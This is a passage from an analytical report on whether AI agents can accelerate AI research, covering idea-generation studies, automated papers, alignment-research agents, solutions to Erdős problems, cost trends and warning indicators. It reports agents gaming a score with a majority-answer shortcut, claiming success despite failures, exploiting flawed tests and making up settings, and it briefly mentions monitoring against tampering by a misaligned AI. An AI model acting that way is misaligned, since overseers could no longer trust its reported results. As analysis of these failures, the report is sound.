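One of the ideas, which Claude Opus 4.5 proposed without looking anything up, was an architecture change that mixes the previous two or three tokens into each token's representation before every attention layer. It closely resembles the "canon layer", which a human researcher had described in a 2025 paper. If the model arrived at the idea independently, it did better than the 2024 ratings would suggest, since an expert had considered the idea worth publishing. But its training data may have included an earlier account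 of the layer, and Si and colleagues did not try to assess novelty.

### Whole papers, and the people who judged them

The AI Scientist, a system developed by the company Sakana AI and university researchers, automates the entire research process, from generating an idea and checking it against the literature to running the experiments and writing the paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that they submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

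The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If three ordinary human papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time. So the result is compatible with average workshop quality, but also with much lower quality. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

People also chose which outputs went forward at each stage. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. The experiment therefore shows what the system can produce but not how often. A forecaster would want to know how many ideas and drafts the team discarded for each paper it kept.

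Blind review is a noisy test. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite these figures as a reason to try a stricter test. They gave an agent the research question of an unpublished conference paper, then asked that paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, to review what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the answer because the paper was unpublished.

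They did this with two papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tables of data meets unfamiliar inputs. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for the language model and separate credit for GPUs. It did all the engineering without help, although nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question beforehand had predicted that it would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. But the authors clearly rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

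The first result scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest rating. The second scored 2 out of 4 for originality, clarity and significance, and no higher on anything else. The authors said that the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ones, but the agent went wrong when it followed them up. In the first project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In both projects, it dropped its most ambitious idea within ten hours because of tests on small or hand-picked data. When its automated reviewers found fault with the drafts, it added caveats and kept the same approach. It finished with more than half of its language-model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software failed in much the same ways.

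An agent that gives up this early would judge architectures poorly, because it would drop designs that help only at large scale. But Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their result, which covers only two questions. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these and how much consists of improving a measured score. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 have also come out since.

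### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents do much better when the goal is a measured score. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, nine Claude agents recovered far more of the performance gap than two people did. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two people spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents therefore beat well-tuned existing methods, which is a lower bar than beating new ideas from human experts.

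Some of the agents' methods were unusual. One kept only the training examples whose labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar texts internally. Wen and colleagues call this idea alien. It recovered 75% of the gap, which was not the best result. They also tested two of the agents' ideas on new data. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other failed on code. They then tried one of the better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the strong model's judgments was too crude, but they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which they were found.

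The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. Such a method is new and gets high scores, but it is useless for the research's intended purpose.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner set up a more demanding comparison with people in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. For seven of the ten, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score on deception, while the human ideas closed 20%.

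Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also started 30 searches from one of the human ideas and 30 without any, and the two groups did about equally well. This result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that an expert's initial idea adds little for problems of this kind.

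These methods also transferred better, working on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The starting models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones were still small by commercial standards. Chen and colleagues think that using several benchmarks helped, because searches that optimised a single benchmark produced methods that did not generalise. Using several benchmarks would probably help architecture searches too, where a single retrieval test can dominate the choice of design.

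### Open problems in mathematics

The clearest evidence that language models can be original comes from mathematics. If many people have worked on a problem for decades without solving it, a correct solution is new and probably not obvious. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), an OpenAI model's resolution of the unit distance problem, an Erdős conjecture, is enough to prove that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

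In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of Astra had solved ten more open problems. All of them had been open for at least ten years, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. OpenAI also published proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that uses a small program called the kernel to check every step.

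An announcement of this kind leaves out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the public catalogue of Erdős problems, picked them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. He chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model gets one attempt at each, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

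Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and ended up with five solutions.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
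| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The cheapest successful attempts at those five problems cost less than $1,600 combined. More than 99% of the money went on repeats and failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

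OpenAI's ten solutions cost an estimated $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. This estimate covers the text of the solutions but apparently not the failed attempts, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's much higher figure of $44,000. The difference is roughly the cost of not knowing in advance which problems a model can solve. Success becomes much easier once people know. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat after OpenAI's announcement. He adds that often the only barrier is asking the right question.

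A quarter of the problems were solved within three months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty in August, when he estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this quality in total. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and we can't tell from the proofs alone how many attempts failed.

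The test may understate the models' mathematical ability, because they have to translate each discovery into Lean. The original proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

### Checking a proof and checking a design

When a model writes a proof in Lean, Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model. Rejecting a bad proof takes almost no effort. SiliconANGLE notes that mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and decide whether the result matters. They can check the statement once, before the model attempts any proofs.

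Researchers have to train a new architecture to find out whether it is better, because no program can determine this from its code. Even then, the result is statistical and, unlike a proof, may change with more compute or different data.

This difference matters most when good ideas are rare. Suppose one new design in a hundred is better than the baseline, and a test passes every good design and 5% of the others. Of 10,000 designs, 100 good ones and 495 others will pass, so about one in six of the designs that pass is better than the baseline. A second independent test with the same error rates would raise that share to 80%, but it would require another 595 training runs, plus more for the baseline. A proof checker produces practically no false successes, however many attempts a lab makes.

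Proof checkers also help during the work. Lean reports which step fails, and the language model can repair it within seconds. A training run, by contrast, returns a few noisy numbers after minutes or hours, with little indication of what went wrong.

Language models could in principle evaluate designs that nobody has trained, using little compute, but the evidence is mixed. In the AI Scientist project, an automated reviewer matched real conference decisions with 66% accuracy on papers too recent to be in its training data, which is about the level at which human reviewers agree with each other. But when Si and colleagues tested language models on ideas without results, the best reached 53%, barely better than chance. Language models seem able to judge finished studies moderately well, but only after the experiments have been run.

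Mathematics therefore shows that models can have original ideas, and says much less about how soon they will find original architectures.

### The sceptical case

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Thane Ruthenis, two writers who doubt that current methods will soon produce general AI, are among those who think language models are less original than they look. On this view, a model recombines patterns learned from human work. Some combinations are new and a few are useful, but the model does not form the new concepts that open up a field. The results look better than they are because people choose the questions, discard the bad outputs and publish the good ones.

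In the 2024 study, most of the machine ideas' advantage over the human ones came from a person's judgement about which machine ideas to keep. The machine ideas led by 0.17 points overall when a language model picked the best of them, and by 0.66 points when one of the researchers did.

| Result | Who set the question | What selected the output |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's workshop paper | People set the theme, the system chose the topic | People, at each stage |
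| The two conference questions | The human authors | The agent |
| Weak supervisors and strong models | Anthropic's researchers | A test score |
| Ten alignment failures | Anthropic's researchers | Test scores |
| Erdős problems 74 and 126 | Erdős, and Bloom's selection | The proof checker |

The 2026 results weaken the claim about people picking outputs. Epoch AI fixed the problems, the budget and the number of attempts in advance and reported every failure, and no person chose between good and bad proofs. A model can do without human selection when a reliable automatic test exists. The two conference projects had no such test, so the agent had to judge its own work, and it failed.

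The claim about questions is better supported, since people set the question, or at least the theme, in every row. For architectures, the question would be something like what today's attention layers do badly and whether that matters. The agents in the controlled experiments hardly had to ask it, because they received a baseline to improve and a score to raise.

Whether the models only recombine existing ideas is harder to settle. A proof can solve a famous problem using only techniques already in the literature, and mathematicians need time to work out how much in these proofs is new. People also build most of their results from existing parts. If sceptics count solving a decades-old problem as recombination, then recombination is a powerful method. They would then be arguing about the size of the steps, and would expect agents to produce a steady supply of modest improvements but no successor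 to the transformer.

The two views could be distinguished if an agent received only a broad goal, such as building a language model that learns more from the same data, and came up with a mechanism that human researchers then adopted as the starting point for their own work. The table contains no such result. The agents' new layers come closest, but they mostly rearrange known ideas within a narrow family.

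### Why a thousand copies don't have a thousand ideas

A lab can run many copies of one model, but the copies tend to produce the same ideas. This matters for theories of rapid progress, which often treat each copy as another researcher. In the 2024 study, the agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, and its instructions included the titles of earlier ideas so that it would avoid repeating them. Only about 200 of the ideas on each topic were distinct, and that number had almost stopped growing by the end.

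A simple model shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Suppose a language model draws at random from $K$ possible ideas, all equally likely. After $N$ draws, the expected number of different ideas is

$$D = K\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}\right]$$

With $K = 200$, 100 draws give about 79 different ideas, 400 give about 173, and 4,000 give essentially all 200. Some ideas are much more likely than others, so the number of different ideas actually levels off more gradually than this. If 1% of ideas work, 200 distinct ideas would contain about two successes, compared with about 40 among 4,000 independent ideas.

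Training on results can make the problem worse. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward an open model, Qwen3-30B, for ideas that did well in the speedrun task. At first, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of two simple changes, using a different normalisation or averaging several saved copies of the network. After 68 rounds of training, 119 of the 128 were. The average score improved because these changes were easy to code and seldom failed, but the best score, which is what matters for discovery, did not.

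Without assigned directions, the agents in Anthropic's first experiment also converged on similar methods, mostly ones in which a model learns from its own predictions. When the team gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction, their methods stayed different, and they improved faster and finished with a better result. But in the second experiment, starting five agents from different human ideas did not help, and the variety of their methods was not clearly related to their progress. Perhaps variety matters less when agents can read the literature and one another's results, or when a problem has many adequate solutions. Variety should matter more in architecture research if the aim is to find designs outside the current family.

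To make the agents' methods more novel, Chen and colleagues added a language-model judge that rejected any method it considered too familiar. This raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, about the same as the agents' methods without the judge. The more novel methods sometimes worked better too. However, a language model assigned these novelty scores, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language-model reviewers pay too little attention to novelty compared with experts.

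A lab running a large parallel search could report how many distinct ideas survive independent testing with ten, a hundred and a thousand agents. If that number grows almost as fast as the number of agents, adding copies of a model is like adding researchers. If it barely grows, the lab will need a different model, or people with different questions, to find the next design.

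## The cost and reliability of machine reasoning

Every architecture search spends money on ideas that fail, so cheaper reasoning should help. Language models have become much cheaper since 2023, but most published figures give the price per token, while a lab cares about the cost of finding a better design. An intermediate measure is the cost per attempt, which covers everything an agent spends on one idea.

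These prices can change separately. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) analyzed the costs of a software-repair agent, using the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, the text the agent wrote made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost. About 90% of the tokens were cached input, earlier text that the agent rereads at a reduced price, which accounted for 27% of the cost. Halving the price of output would therefore cut the total cost by 27%, while halving the price of cached input would cut it by 13%. An attempt also costs more if the model reasons for longer, even if the price per token stays the same.

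### How fast prices are falling

The first large estimates tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens, about 310 times cheaper. Epoch AI fitted a trend to such data and found that the price of matching GPT-4's score had fallen 40-fold a year. For other scores and benchmarks, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest declines would last.

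Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared the cost of running benchmarks and found a slower decline, 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI published a second study in September 2026, described in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report from Pplware. The study counts the tokens a model uses as well as their price, and estimates that the cost of a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 answered GPQA questions for $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

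*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives by far the lowest estimate. Zhu placed hundreds of models on one capability scale and calculated how the posted price at a fixed capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first study | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
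| Epoch AI, second study | A test question, on the cheapest route to a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, fixed capability | A token, averaged over the models on sale | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, same model over time | A token | 1.07-fold |

Epoch AI's and Zhu's estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's main index weights popular and unpopular models equally. But this can't explain the whole gap. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, the price still fell just 1.6-fold a year.

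The measured rate of decline also depends on the age of the milestone. In Epoch AI's second study, the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Studies of recent milestones will therefore find much faster declines than studies of older ones.

Zhu found that half of the index's total decline occurred in February and September 2025, because cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data in those months. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The capability scale is also uncertain, because six of the benchmarks behind it show signs that models may have trained on the questions. Without those six, the decline slows to about 29% a year and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

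None of this shows whether the price of a completed task has risen or fallen. Zhu tried to measure the change, but withdrew an early result and now reports that the data are compatible with either. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they could not show whether models had started to use more or fewer tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Research agents mostly run on frontier models, so a lab's spending can grow even as the price of last year's abilities falls sharply.

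### Why reasoning gets cheaper

Falling prices are weak evidence of better architectures because they can have other causes. *The Price of Progress* attributes about a 3-fold yearly decline to algorithms, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about a 1.3-fold decline to hardware. Together, these account for about a 3.9-fold decline. The total decline is 5- to 10-fold, so something else must contribute another 1.3- to 2.6-fold, and competition between sellers is the obvious candidate.

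The algorithmic part is uncertain too, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. It also includes distillation, better training data and better code for running models, and nobody has separated out architecture's share.

Chips for running agents are also becoming more plentiful. According to Epoch AI, total capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, which can limit how fast a model generates text.

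Companies can change prices for reasons that outsiders cannot see. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency gains that the model had helped to find. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that it came three weeks after launch, when OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI gave a clear figure for only one of the gains, a saving of about 13% of the compute per token from the speculator for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's price cut must reflect many other savings, a lower profit margin, or both.

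Shrinking profit margins could also explain why the price of new abilities falls so quickly. Epoch AI's researchers suggest, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium, which competition then removes. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, the cost of producing an answer fell less steeply at first than the price did.

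### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose an attempt costs $a$, checking it costs $c$, and a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed. If the lab checks every attempt and the check is always right, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average for each success, so

$$\text{cost per accepted result} = \frac{a+c}{p}$$

| Case | Attempt | Check | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $100 | 5% | $2,200 |
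| Reasoning ten times cheaper | $1 | $100 | 5% | $2,020 |
| Success four times as frequent | $10 | $100 | 20% | $550 |
| Check ten times cheaper | $10 | $10 | 5% | $400 |
| More expensive reasoning, better ideas | $100 | $100 | 20% | $1,000 |

Making the reasoning ten times cheaper saves only 8%, because most of the money goes on checks. Raising the success rate to 20% saves 75%. In the last row, the lab pays ten times as much for the reasoning in each attempt, but each result still costs less than half the original amount. With these numbers, it would be worth paying up to $340 per attempt for reasoning from a model that succeeds 20% of the time.

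In mathematics, a proof checker makes the cost of checking an attempt, $c$, almost zero, so making attempts ten times cheaper makes a proof about ten times cheaper. Checking an architecture, however, requires a training run. If experiments make up 80% of the total cost, roughly as in METR's study of the nanoGPT speedrun, language models that cost 13 times less would reduce the total by 18%, and free ones would reduce it by 20%. Experiments would probably make up an even larger share in a search that has to confirm its best architectures in large models.

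Cheap reasoning could help more if the lab used it to decide which designs to train. If a reviewing agent cost $10 per idea, approved 90% of the good ideas and rejected 80% of the bad ones, only about a quarter of the ideas would reach a training run, and the cost per accepted result would fall from $2,200 to about $970. But if the reviewer were right just 53% of the time, the best rate Si and colleagues found for ideas without results, the cost would rise to about $2,540, because the lab would be paying for reviews that reject nearly half of its good ideas. A forecaster would want evidence that models can predict the results of architecture experiments before counting on this saving.

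### Reliability and average accuracy

An agent is reliable if it succeeds again when someone repeats the task, both under the same conditions and after small changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a reworded request. Average accuracy doesn't measure this, because two agents could each succeed in 50% of their attempts over a set of tasks, one by always solving the same half and the other by having an even chance on every task.

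| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Solves a random task four times in a row | 50% | 6% |
| Solves it at least once in four tries | 50% | 94% |

The first agent would be the better engineer once its users had learned which tasks it can do. The second would be the better mathematician, because a proof checker can identify its correct proofs. A lab doing architecture research can repeat some attempts but not many, so it needs to know which kind of agent it has.

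Few recent studies test whether an agent still succeeds when conditions change. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* gave an agent five software repairs, described each in eleven ways, and varied how much the model reasoned. On four of the five, the agent nearly always succeeded, except when it worked at low effort from the original bug report for astropy, an astronomy library. In that case it fixed the fault 47% of the time. It succeeded 99% of the time at higher effort with the same report, and 99.6% of the time overall with the ten other, more structured descriptions. An average over all five tasks would hide the failure rate of about one half in this situation. If a research agent reacts to wording in the same way, it may reject a good layer because somebody described it badly.

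Models with high benchmark scores can still have such weaknesses. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Errors over many steps

Research takes many steps, and a single error can ruin the result. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q$, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$.

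| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate over 20 steps and raises it about 60-fold over 100, though the improvement looks minor on a benchmark. Better reliability could therefore speed up research suddenly, even if the ideas were no better. In the cost formula, $p$ for a 20-step task would rise from 36% to 82%, and the cost per result would fall by more than half.

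Real agents do better than this formula predicts if they notice their mistakes. Suppose an agent with 95% success per step detects half of its errors and retries each of those steps once. Over 20 steps, its success rate rises from 36% to 59%. If it detects 90% of its errors, the rate reaches 86%.

Retrying works only if the agent detects the error and has a fair chance of avoiding it the second time. A crash is easy to detect, but a layer that runs and computes something slightly different from the intended formula may go unnoticed, and the agent will then attribute a poor score to the idea instead of the code. A second attempt also won't help much if the agent repeats the mistake, as Grok 4.5 did in Prime Intellect's tests.

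### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon combines difficulty and length in one number. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, then estimates a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

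A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. If fatal errors came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. The real relation varies between models, but horizons at higher success rates matter more to a lab that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Even the 80% horizon is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show whether a model would succeed again on a task it has already solved.

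A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimated growth rate also depends on where the trend begins. METR's January data give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023, or 17-fold and 7-fold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates current growth at about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. According to the post, growth will probably slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending, because companies could then no longer expand it so quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, or about 7-fold growth a year.

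The philosopher Toby Ord objects that these charts leave out the cost of the work. He writes that over seven years, models have become about 4,000 times larger and now produce about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that tasks have become more expensive mainly because they are longer. It estimates that models do tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what people would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. Epoch AI, also replying to Ord, agrees that harder tasks often inherently need more steps, so the long outputs are not simply waste.

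If Redwood's 3% is the cost of one attempt, each success costs about 6% of the human price, because only half of the attempts succeed. If a person also has to check every attempt, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, the cost per accepted result rises to $(3\% + 10\%)/0.5$, or 26% of the human price. Checking would account for more than three quarters of that cost, so cheaper tokens would do little to reduce the total.

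### How research agents fail

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, followed four attempts to have agents write a machine learning paper with little human help. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure, all of which could distort a search for architectures.

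| Failure | Example in the study | Possible effect on an architecture search |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from training data | Used outdated libraries despite instructions to look for new ones | Replaces an unusual layer with a familiar one |
| Drift to a simpler plan | Switched to a simpler method after 1% of the training steps | Reports a result for a design that nobody proposed |
| Loss of context | Made up settings instead of using those in the plan | Compares two designs under different conditions |
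| Premature claims of success | Reported success despite clear failures | Announces a discovery that isn't there |
| Missing practical knowledge | Continued with a baseline 95% below its published level | Makes almost any new design look better |
| Poor experimental judgement | Used a single random seed | Mistakes luck for progress |

Some of these errors would create false discoveries and others would hide real ones. Drift can do both, since the agent may credit a new idea with the performance of the standard method it used instead, or blame the idea for a poor substitute's faults. In the study, agents often judged an experiment from their own written summary of it, which had left out the bad news. Trehan and Chopra recommend checking the raw logs.

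The study is small. The researchers ran each idea once and noted the failures they saw without counting them. Its main models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Some of the practical problems have since become less serious. Kirgis and colleagues' agent managed the engineering without help, but its judgement was still poor. Overconfidence may also be lasting longer than the practical problems. Epoch AI asked in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

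Agents also sometimes exploit a flaw in the score, with or without anything like intent. For example, a faulty test might give a layer access to part of the answer. The layer's error would then fall sharply, which would look like a major discovery to a reader who saw only the numbers. The code would run, and the result would hold up under new random seeds because the flaw would be present in every run.

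Low-cost attempts make it more likely that a search will find a design that exploits a flaw in the test. If one design in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a search of 1,000 designs has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a search of 10,000 almost certainly will. The search then selects that design because it has the best score. Repeating the same test can't expose the problem, so someone has to run a separately written test and compare the design's code with its description. Unusually large gains should be checked this way before anyone treats them as a sign of acceleration.

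### What would be a strong sign

A large fall in the full cost of each verified research result would be the most informative change. That cost includes failed attempts, training runs, human supervision and the final check. Suppose a lab starts with the costs in the first row of the earlier table, and its cost per confirmed design falls from $2,200 to $550 over a year. Free reasoning alone would lower the cost only to $2,000, so most of the saving must come from better attempts or cheaper checks.

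To tell these apart, the lab could also report how many training runs it needed for each confirmed gain, and how much compute each run used. Cheaper chips, price cuts and distillation would lower the cost of the runs without changing how many were needed. If the lab went from one confirmed gain in 20 runs to one in five, and the gains stayed the same size, its agents would probably have become better at choosing or implementing designs.

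To compare old and new agents fairly, researchers should give them the same starting design, one whose later improvements are unpublished, and the same limit on training runs. A separate team should then test what the agents find.

A single winner is not enough to estimate a success rate. Liu and colleagues tried only their best design, CFDN, at the larger size, so nobody knows how many of the other 62 would also have beaten the baseline at that size. A lab could also train a random sample of the rejected designs at the larger size. At a 5% success rate, 100 candidates would yield about five confirmed designs, give or take two, and chance would be unlikely to explain a rise to 20.

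## What researchers said in advance would be a warning

If a lab's success rate rose from one design in 20 to one in five, its staff could decide after seeing the number whether to call it a breakthrough or a lucky year, unless they had said beforehand what would count as a sign of faster progress. Choosing the sign afterwards also makes false alarms likely, just as testing many changes to the transformer did. With ten possible signs, each with an independent 10% chance of appearing even if nothing has sped up, the risk of a false alarm is 10% for a forecaster who names one sign in advance and 65% for one who waits to see which signs appear.

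A long list of warning signs published in advance has the same weakness unless it states how many signs must appear and how strong they must be. The main lists were published between early 2025 and March 2026, and only some state this.

### Signs that the public could see

Steve Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, described a slow and a fast scenario and looked for observations that would distinguish them. Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI has had no world-changing effect by 2035, while in the fast one AGI could arrive around the end of 2028, or a little earlier with a lot of luck. If the fast scenario was correct, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in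 2026. The indicators include reasoning models that do well on tasks without clear right answers, agents that people trust with many hours of work, and continued rapid growth in spending on data centres.

Newman's indicator closest to architecture is the rate of breakthroughs. The fast path would require at least one fundamentally new technique a year that is as important as the first reasoning models. On the slow path, breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer come only every few years. A rate is a good sign to use because people can measure it, but Newman gives no test for which breakthroughs are important enough to count. New training methods would also qualify, as would ideas that came entirely from people.

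Newman considers AI's effect on AI research the most important question. He left it off his public list because he doubted that anyone outside the leading labs could observe that effect.

### A threshold for laboratories

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough note, is written for people who can see such a warning. It treats an AI as dangerous if it could make a lab's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, counting as software progress every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power.

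The note proposes two early warnings. The first is progress within 18 months that would have taken three years at the old pace, plausibly because of AI. A lab would measure its progress every two months, and the window is long so that a short run of luck doesn't trigger the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. The second warning, meant to catch a jump too sudden for the first, is an agent that can do many research tasks alone, for example five out of a set of ten. After either warning, Forethought wants the lab to pause development unless it already has strong protections, including security that can keep a state from stealing the model, monitoring that stops a misaligned AI from tampering with its successors, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions.

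The first warning can also be applied to architectures. If the compute needed for a given result used to fall $g$-fold a year, the warning is met when it falls $g^3$-fold in 18 months. With $g = 2$, that is 8-fold instead of the usual 2.8-fold. Four designs that each cut compute 1.3-fold would supply the extra factor of about 2.8 if their gains multiplied in full. If agents found four such designs in 18 months, and all four kept their advantage at full size, the warning would be met even with the rest of the lab working at its old pace.

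This threshold is precise, but it depends on an imprecise baseline. If a lab believed its old rate was 2-fold a year when it was really 3-fold, an 8-fold fall in 18 months would appear to be twice its normal pace but would be only 1.26 times that pace.

A doubling means different things on different lists. Forethought would have a lab pause when software progress doubles, while Newman's slow future already includes AI that doubles the speed of researchers seeking breakthroughs. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, but that figure includes the effect of added compute. If compute and software each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, which would put it at Forethought's danger level. If compute also grew faster, software progress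 may be well below that level.

### What companies could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. The paper comes from GovAI, which researches AI governance. Six of the metrics are relevant to architecture.

| Metric | Data it needs | Commercial sensitivity | Use for architecture |
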